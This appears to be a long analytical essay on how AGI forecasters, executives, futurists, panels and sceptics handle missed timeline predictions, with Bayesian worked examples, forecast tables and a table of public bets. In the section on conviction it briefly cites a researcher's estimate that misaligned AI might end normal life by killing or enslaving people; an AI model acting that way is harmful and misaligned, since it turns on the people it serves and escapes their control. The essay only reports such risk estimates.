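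The figure also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Applying the same 80% share to 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3. That is close to the speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has written with the AI Futures forecasters, had predicted for the year, according to Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. The lower figure may reflect the industry better, but the date of the first Superhuman AI Researcher depends on the fastest company. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic is pulling ahead or was catching up, and a company that is catching up tends to slow down once it reaches the front.

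### The 4% problem

In August, when the forecasts were less than three months old, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive they had, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues reported this themselves.

Someone who learns that a 4% event has apparently happened can blame the model or doubt the report. The right balance depends on how far she trusted each. Suppose she trusted the model completely. Suppose also that METR would produce an estimate this high 70% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 15% of the time if the true figure were lower. (Both numbers are invented.) After reading the report, she should give the speed-up a chance of

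(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 16%.

If she had instead given the model a 50% chance of being badly wrong, and the speed-up a 40% chance in that case, she would have started at 22% and would now be at 57%. So a confident November forecast makes sense only for someone who already had serious doubts about the model, as Kokotajlo did. He wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust it much even on dates, though he trusted it more than any other single method.

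The forecasters then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI systems' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
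| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Five of the six give 2027, but they are not all independent. Several rely on figures from inside Anthropic, either directly or through METR, and would all be wrong if those figures were.

For the last method, the forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and discarded the runs that did not match METR's results. Another weakness is that the February date comes from extreme runs of a model that had just failed badly, since with Kokotajlo's settings they kept fewer than one run in 25. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. They tried to find out why the model had been wrong but wrote that they could not reach strong conclusions.

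### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and when Anthropic cut most of the key evidence, METR could only disclose the cuts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

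Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so add to the danger that worries METR. If he is right, the secrecy is justified, but it still hides evidence.

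METR takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that month, and investors like to hear of rapid progress. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, which would be odd if the company wanted to exaggerate it.

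A better check is to compare Anthropic's figure with other companies' data. OpenAI published richer data in November, and on a measure similar to METR's main one it found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Its staff still found AI very valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. Both results could be true if Anthropic uses AI better or measures progress differently. But a forecaster who moves a date by a year or more because of Anthropic's figure should give OpenAI's some weight in the other direction.

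### Sixteen minutes

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the forecasters are measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI systems succeed at tasks their employees give them. The systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

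By his calculation, METR-style estimates for current models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long. He grants that METR and the forecasters expected some gap, because a specialist who knows the code can finish a task much faster than the skilled outsiders METR timed. But people had estimated that gap at up to tenfold.

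Naam also acknowledges that steady doubling soon closes even a 100-fold gap, which is only about seven doublings. His stronger point is that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implies.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to handle projects of at least a month at that success rate, the horizon would have to grow from 16 minutes to about 10,000, the number of minutes in a working month. That takes a little over nine doublings, which would last until late 2029 at four months each. To finish by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double every six weeks.

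Employees choose which tasks to hand over, and they tend to give systems harder and vaguer work as the systems improve, which can hold down the success rate while ability rises. Even so, a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do messy research, so the workplace figures are closer to the milestone than test scores are. The November forecast rests on Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, so both findings could be right.

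### Too late, and perhaps too far

On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the forecasters moved in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for some time.

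The record gives some support to this charge of slow updating. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected to move towards earlier dates, and he then did so three times in a row. By itself, that proves little, because a forecaster who is equally likely to move either way each time will make three moves in the same direction a quarter of the time. But if Anthropic's September figure was credible, the forecasters could have made part of the November change in September.

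Mowshowitz gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 less than a 50% chance, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the AI 2027 authors were too slow to change their dates and have now moved them too far. He adds that only what happens next matters, not past failures of prediction. That may be true for somebody deciding how to prepare, but past failures are most of the evidence available to somebody deciding whom to believe.

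### Revision or attachment

Of the items on the checklist for telling revision from excuse, the forecasters do best on restating what they said before. The November post gives Kokotajlo's old median and the under-4% figure, and the August post has an appendix tracing their AGI forecasts back to 2021. They have also invited others to test them. In January 2026, Lifland asked readers to predict that year's test scores, revenue and coding uplift.

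The AI 2027 forecasters were less consistent about which event they were forecasting. Their headlines featured a different milestone in each of April 2025, December 2025 and November 2026. But in December they ran the superhuman coder through both the old and the new model, and in November they gave their previous dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their TED-AI charts also provide one continuous series, which critics should use to measure how far the forecasters have moved.

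Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved more than two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, but the date by which he gave it a 10% chance of arriving stayed at mid-2027. The median alone doesn't show that he had mostly stopped expecting a very long wait but had not become more confident that the Automated Coder would arrive within the next year.

Outsiders could check the reasons for the December revision, and anyone can change the model's settings on the project's website. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind the November revision.

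A critic who suspects the forecasters are attached to 2027 can point out that they treated their model differently on two occasions. In December 2025 the model gave later dates than Kokotajlo's intuition, and he largely accepted its result. In November 2026 METR's estimate pointed to earlier dates than the model did, and the forecasters overrode the model within five days. The update's title, with its claim that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "After All", adds to the suspicion. A defender would answer that METR's estimate, however uncertain, is an observation, and that observations should take precedence over a model.

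"After all" is also misleading because 2027 is a new date for Lifland. At publication, his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a further step, was still about 2030 until November. Attachment to the original year can't explain why he now gives an earlier date than he ever did while people were dismissing the scenario as too early. It could explain Kokotajlo's move better, since he always expected something close to the scenario, but he spent most of 2026 with published dates that contradicted its title.

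Up to August, the forecasters revised their dates well, naming their errors, publishing grades and making changes in both directions. They didn't double down, since they conceded ground when their own checks went against them and moved their dates earlier when the published measurements sped up. The November revision is weaker. Its more likely fault is overreaction to a single report about one company, and the sceptics' data from OpenAI and Google are a good reason to think the date is too early.

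In April 2025, the forecasters considered 2027 only the most likely single year. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027, so if none does, that will count against them more than it would have under the original forecast.

The forecast assumes that AI companies won't deliberately slow down by a substantial amount, but the forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If the companies slow down only partly, the forecasters could rely on that assumption only if they had said in advance how much slowing counts as substantial and how far it would move the date.

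## Missed predictions by executives, futurists, panels and sceptics

The AI Futures Project publishes its old median forecasts beside its new ones, but few other people with a public date for AGI keep such a record. Most give their dates in interviews, often without a probability, and leave others to notice when a date passes.

### Elon Musk's dates

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has given several dates since 2024.

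| When he spoke | What he predicted or declared | When it was due |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 |
| Early January 2026 | "We have entered the technological singularity" | Already under way |
| Later in January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 |
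| September 2026 | AI better than people in every field | End of 2027 or 2028 |
| 22 November 2026 | "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived" | Already here |

The date Musk gave in 2024 was already a change from his earlier one of 2029, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). He told the same interviewer that AGI, if it meant AI "smarter than the smartest human", was "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), which gave him until April 2026. His later dates imply that he missed both deadlines.

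Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, says Musk routinely makes bold predictions, misses them and quietly moves the dates. Marcus (2026) makes the same complaint in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. He says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

The complaint is mostly fair. In January 2026 Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of the year, and would come "no later than next year". He didn't mention the missed 2025 date there or in his August post. His deadline was 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026. AI improved a great deal between those dates, so someone could honestly have kept expecting AGI in a year or two. But Musk would have needed to say that the earlier date had failed, and what he had learned since that kept the wait so short. He closed the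 Davos interview by saying that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", which is a reason not to treat his dates as best guesses.

He also changed the predicted event. On a podcast at the start of January 2026, about a week after his first deadline, he said that the singularity had begun. LaPresse (2026) reports that he described it as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. At Davos later that month, he still placed AI smarter than any human in the future. Both statements can be true only if "the singularity" means the start of a process rather than the point at which machines overtake people. Of the four responses to a miss, this is closest to reinterpretation, combined with postponement.

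In September, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported another version of Musk's prediction. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a system that had reached it, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His objection counts against Musk's declaration if "superintelligence" includes physical skills, but Musk hadn't said in advance whether it did. It would not count against Musk's August prediction, which covered only digital work that "doesn't require shaping atoms".

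When Musk repeated his singularity claim that summer, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) wrote that he had "doubled down". In the stricter sense, doubling down means keeping a belief despite evidence against it, but AI progress in 2026 was faster than many people had expected. Musk did avoid admitting that his earlier date was wrong.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that an expert disagreed that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proved it. By the start of September, Altman was saying that a year earlier he hadn't expected a short path to superintelligence, but "now I think it may happen". This is a revision, since he gives both his old view and his new one. But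 it is odd to say that the singularity is already here and that superintelligence only may happen, because the usual argument for a singularity starts from machines smarter than people.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei said the world was "three to six months" from AI "writing 90 percent of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...", though human programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it.

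The six months Amodei had given his prediction ended in September 2025. That month he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people thought he had been wrong only "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, he said he meant many teams, "not uniformly".

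Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. The answer depends on which code one counts.

| What one counts | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, October 2025 | About 50% |
| The same, for a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Closer to 90% than 50% |
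| Code at Microsoft, mid-2025 | About 30% |

The Microsoft figure comes from AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, and is less reliable than the others. Redwood charitably assumed that Amodei was talking only about Anthropic, and still concluded that his prediction was probably false. The more natural reading is that he meant programming in general, and on that reading the miss is larger.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code in May, fourteen months after Amodei's prediction. A company that had passed 90% would probably have said so, so it is hard to believe that the figure was already 90% in October 2025. Amodei reinterpreted the prediction by narrowing it from "the code" to code at Anthropic and its partners, and then to code from some of their teams.

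Redwood also estimated how much the miss should lower confidence in Amodei's view. It interpreted his words as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. Redwood's writer, who had expected a miss, would have given it a little over twice that probability. A reader who had trusted the two equally should afterwards be about 67% confident in Redwood's view and 33% confident in Amodei's. Redwood was less worried about this modest loss than about Amodei not having admitted the mistake. It noted that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast, while Anthropic's plans for reducing the dangers of AI depend on people trusting what the company says.

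One doubter, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, publicly changed his mind. He had saved Amodei's prediction for its anniversary, suspecting that it "would make for a laugh". *Claim Chowder* (2026), which he published on 13 March, instead said that 90% might well be right by then and was probably too low, though it offered no measurement. He still thought the prediction was too simple, because programmers had not just handed over the typing they used to do.

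Amodei made a bigger forecast in the same talk, giving a 70 or 80 percent chance that within two, three or perhaps four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely. The earliest of those dates is March 2027. If progress stopped, he said, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", which is a lot of leeway for a forecast of only two to four years.

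### Two futurists

Ray Kurzweil has graded his own predictions in public, which few forecasters do. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that the event would happen within a couple of years. He counted these late predictions as successes in his claimed rate of 86%, which falls to 78% without them.

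Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list, quotes him as expecting a $1,000 computer that matched the human brain's computing ability, and machines that "routinely pass the Turing Test", in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has kept his main date, 2029 for human-level AI, since 1999. For most of that time it looked far too early, but it is now later than the dates the AI Futures Project gives for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

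Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, stopped giving dates. In 2001 he guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but none did. At the time he was trying to help create superintelligence. In a series of essays in 2008 he disowned much of his early thinking, above all the belief that a superintelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, and he now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

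This was a major revision, but it concerned what superintelligence would do more than when it would come. He has since said he prefers not to name years. This avoids the charge of moving a date, but it also makes his present warning of extinction much harder to score than his old guess.

### What the panels did

A crowd of forecasters has no leader with a reputation to protect, so it should be able to change its forecast more easily. The Metaculus date for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. In late July 2026 the site's median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". The "general AI" question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, among other things, which probably accounts for much of the four-year gap. Because of that requirement, forecasters also can't drop physical skills from the definition when a date approaches,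 as Musk did.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI academics, whose median forecast for machines being better than people at every task was 2047. In a later survey the median was 2042. The forecast moved earlier in a group that includes many doubters, though the two surveys may not have had the same respondents.

Asking forecasters about the coming year and checking their answers is a better test of their judgement. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to make predictions for 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which had an interest in the outcome because the survey partly tested its worldview.

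| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
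| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected AGI soon therefore underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it on these questions. Their one clear overestimate of AI itself, on SWE-bench Verified, may have more to do with the test than with AI. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found faulty checks in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models most often failed. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved everything fairly might have scored only about 84%.

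The survey also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better overall, but the difference could be due to chance. So expecting AGI soon doesn't seem to have badly distorted people's forecasts for the following year. It may still distort their forecasts for the following decade, which a one-year survey can't test.

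### Forecasts that expected too little

The most influential long forecast of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. It then estimated when companies could afford that much, and put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the reasoning held up but that a single number made the forecast wrong.

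The number was the speed at which researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation. Cotra assumed about 30% a year. Later data collected by Epoch AI suggested about 200%. With spending and chip prices included, she expected the effective computation behind the best systems to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Covering it takes

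12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

years, which is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold. The real models are more complicated, but the effect is similar. When John Crox put the measured figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers about this weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist also picked out that estimate as shaky. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, so if they are right, her forecast will be a worse miss than Amodei's code prediction.

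Nobody can know until AGI arrives whether her conclusion was twenty years too late, as Astral Codex Ten says, but her error on algorithms is already measurable. In 2022 she moved her date to 2040. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage coding tasks that take a person 24 hours, and in March, after a model had reached about 12 hours, she raised this to more than 100 hours, according to the AI Prophecy Index (2025). She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

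Other cautious forecasters have missed in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the tournaments and expert panels behind several of the estimates in this dispute, said in 2026 that recent test scores suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That year its experts still put the median date for AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. They may be right that test scores are weak evidence about AGI. But a forecaster who makes that argument only after underestimating the scores is using the "it doesn't count" defence that critics attribute to believers.

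Prominent sceptics seldom give dates, but Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus have. Brooks, a roboticist, predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, but OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. He reviews his dated predictions every January, which makes him easier to check than most of the people he criticises. In 2024 Marcus correctly predicted that Musk's 2025 date would fail. At the end of that year he set ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, and in September 2026 he wrote that the number it had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't assess them one by one, so readers have to rely on his word, as they did on Amodei's.

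### What the scorecards leave out

Several websites collect failed AI predictions, but none can show how often AGI forecasters double down after a missed forecast.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 people, all of whom missed a deadline because that was the condition for inclusion. It allows one prediction per person, so Musk's repeated dates would count once. The deadline requirement also mostly leaves out people who expected too little, such as the superforecasters who gave the mathematics gold medal a 2.3% chance, since they set no deadline that went unmet. Brooks is the only person among the twelve most recent cases who was too pessimistic, largely because of the list's rules.

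It can also be hard to judge whether a forecast has failed. Keenable counts a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a miss while noting that he had named only the most likely year. The Archive marks Vernor Vinge's prediction as having failed in 2023, though he had allowed until 2030. It also gives a deadline of 2021 to a 1996 passage by Yudkowsky that contains no year. In that passage, once AI reaches human level, its speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, so the passage predicts a singularity four years after human-level AI, whenever that comes, and this has not yet been refuted.

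The AI Prophecy Index uses AI to help grade its entries. The index marked as correct a prediction that big technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, based on the combined revenue of three cloud businesses that also sell ordinary storage and computing. It covers only three forecasters, all known for expecting AI to progress quickly.

The lists also include little about what people did after their predictions failed, the subject of premise 4. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. The Archive's summary of his prediction doesn't include this. There is even less of a record when someone drops a date without announcing it.

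Suppose a share *d* of forecasters double down after a miss, and that a list records them with probability *p* and everyone else with probability *q*. The share of doublers on the list is

dp / (dp + (1 − d)q).

If only 20% of people double down after a missed prediction, but they are five times likelier to attract attention than people who quietly change their minds, they will make up 56% of the list. If the list instead favours, by the same factor, people who announce their revisions, as Cotra does, 56% on the list would mean that 86% double down. Nobody knows how strongly the list favours either group, so a count of famous cases is compatible with almost any true share.

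A usable rate would need people chosen before anyone knew how their forecasts would turn out. The AI Digest's 421 forecasters come close, since they gave a date for human-level machines along with their predictions for 2025. The AI Digest ran another survey for 2026. If enough of the same people answered both, researchers could check whether those whose 2025 predictions were furthest off changed their dates, and by how much.

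## Whether AGI forecasters are placed to double down

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected believers to cling to a failed prophecy if they held it with deep conviction, had made costly commitments to it, could see that events had refuted it, and had other believers around them. These conditions have predicted poorly, since Jensen's followers met all four and stopped recruiting. They are still plausible reasons a belief is hard to drop, so a critic who expects AGI forecasters to behave like believers in a flood prophecy should be able to say which conditions apply.

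### Conviction

Many of the starkest warnings of November 2026 came with middling probabilities. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher whom Wennerberg quotes, gave a "maybe 20%" chance of misaligned AI ending normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through wider damage. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028 at no more than 65%.

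Others have come closer to certainty. Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, said in 2024 that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom, as Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In December of that year Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, made a bet with Gary Marcus about ten tasks, which include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks unless AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. For those stakes to be fair to Brundage, his chance of winning has to be

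20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage wrote that the odds of their bet reflect Brundage's "strong confidence". In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. Brundage has less at risk than it appears, because each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity.

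The firmest convictions in this dispute tend to have no date. One is Yudkowsky's view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which can't be refuted by a year passing without such an AI. A forecaster who gave up a 2027 date for AGI but kept Yudkowsky's view would differ from Dorothy Martin, though they may resemble her, because she kept trusting the messages after the flood they predicted didn't come. The failed flood was evidence against the messages, while a late AGI is hardly evidence about whether AGI would be safe.

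### What people have given up

Some members of the protest group Stop AI lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland to campaign, and police have arrested members for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. According to *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026), Mrinank Sharma also left the company, warning that the world was in peril, though "not just from AI". His resignation is therefore weaker evidence that he believed AGI was near.

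Colbourn planned to keep about half of his holdings for more than five years, because he thought there was about a 50% chance that people would still be around. This hedged him against being wrong, unlike those of Martin's followers who gave away their possessions.

The hedge matters because dissonance depends on how foolish the sacrifice looks afterwards. Charles Laughead's lost job looked foolish when no flood came. Someone who leaves a career over a 20% risk can correctly say later that the likelier outcome happened and the precaution was still sensible, just as a homeowner doesn't regret buying fire insurance when the house doesn't burn down. So a sacrifice made on a modest probability should create less pressure to deny a miss, though this is an inference and may be little comfort to people who have slept in shelters for a cause.

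Vasco Grilo, who wrote the post about Colbourn, became sceptical of AI risk after sending 78% of all his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. He put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million and decided that money did more good in animal welfare.

All of these people are known because they made the news or wrote about themselves online, so their cases don't show how common such commitments are. Many people who work on AI risk have given up little, since the field pays salaries and an engineer can usually find other work.

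### Calm warnings

Wennerberg thinks the public ignores safety researchers in large part because of how they talk. He says Hubinger announces the risk of human extinction as if it were a fun fact, and Shlegeris buries his warning in qualifications. Wennerberg writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he gave extinction next year a 10–50% chance.

Wennerberg suspects that the researchers are suppressing pleasure as well as fear, because imagining oneself in a war against machines is exciting. He cites the AI Futures Project's scenarios. The forecasters describe Plan S, in which companies simply stop development, in a few short paragraphs and call it unrealistic. In Plan A, which they favour, development slows until people trust it, and in 2040 there is an "End Of The World Party" as superintelligence arrives. Wennerberg asks whether a future in which people just go to work and die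 would disappoint the forecasters.

If he is right, the forecasters have a motive to hold on to the belief after a missed date. But he is inferring a feeling from tone and from the length of the scenarios, and the lengths may differ because a plan to stop building something needs less description than a plan to build it slowly. Kokotajlo didn't sound thrilled about the November update; Mother Jones reports that he said he was "scared, sad, and angry".

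The qualifications that annoy Wennerberg also make it easier for forecasters to back down. Shlegeris can lower his estimate from 20% to 10% without admitting that he said anything false. The Stop AI members behind the poster "AI WILL KILL US ALL" have less room to retreat, though they have given no date. Wennerberg says nobody could doubt their sincerity, and they also come closest to Festinger's picture of a believer who has too much at stake to accept being wrong.

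Tone may not be keeping the public away. Stop AI is neither calm nor hard to follow, yet Wennerberg reports that few people outside a small community take existential risk seriously. Robbins's simpler explanation is that people have more pressing problems. He notes that people in Britain respond when surveys raise the dangers of AI, but the subject had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, in which people name the country's problems unprompted.

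Robbins also doubts the sincerity of the British politicians who asked the prime minister for a ban on superintelligence. He argues that if they believed their own warning, they would accept Yudkowsky's proposal to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. That doesn't follow, because someone can think superintelligence would kill everyone and also think that bombing other countries would make things worse.

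### What could refute the belief

A Superhuman AI Researcher is defined by a preference that no company has to act on, so in 2028 people could still disagree about whether one had arrived. Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was too vague to score until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made it more precise. Some warnings can't be scored at all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people in six months. He gave no number, so if May 2027 passes without such a disaster, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was.

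Forecasters can write precise tests for AGI, but these tend to measure something else. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, with pass marks such as more than 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems and a robot that can put away the dishes with an error rate below 1%. Barnett himself thought there was a "huge gap" between doing well on a handful of tests and reshaping the economy. Marcus and Brundage wanted tasks that would be strong evidence of generality, so they ended up with "Oscar-caliber screenplays" and a panel of judges with broad discretion.

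The end of 2027 will still test some of these forecasters more than others. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by then and nobody has slowed down, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about something they thought more likely than not. Shlegeris will have seen the outcome he thought 80% likely. Mowshowitz, who put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher at a little under half on thezvi, will hardly have missed. All of them would find an ordinary 2030 much harder to explain.

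A campaigner could also claim that the campaign prevented the disaster, as Martin did in her Christmas message. The AI Futures Project's forecast allows this claim because it assumes no substantial slowdown. Colbourn gave up that excuse when he bet Grilo, since he has to pay if he is alive, whatever the reason.

### A small world

Someone who forecasts AGI soon is likely to have colleagues, friends and perhaps a spouse who take the idea seriously, which is the kind of social support Festinger had in mind. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small circle of nonprofits. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Redwood Research's post about Anthropic thanks Cotra, Shlegeris, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion.

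But these people argue with each other in public. The Redwood post that thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland argues that Anthropic's prediction probably won't come true. Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in response to a post on the same forum that called for a "short-timelines fire alarm". Its writer retracted it and called their post a better example of constructive dialogue. Checking AI companies' claims is also part of the work at Redwood and METR, while Martin's followers had nobody whose job was to find mistakes in the prophecy.

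The social ties in this circle are well documented. Until a forecast has clearly failed, we can only guess how its members would treat someone who stopped expecting AGI soon, or someone who made a weak excuse for the failure.

### Bets and grades

A bet forces two people to agree in advance on what would count as being wrong.

| Bet | Who expected faster progress | What settles it | Stakes | Result |
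|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002 | Kurzweil | A computer passes an agreed Turing test by 2029 | $20,000, to charity | Open |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Two people who took up the offer | Two of seven milestones by the start of 2026, or of 2030 at 3 to 1 | Up to $1,000 | Both sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | Colbourn | Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027 | €10,000 paid at the start, €20,000 plus inflation to repay | Due January 2028 |
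| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Brundage | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 against $20,000 | Open |

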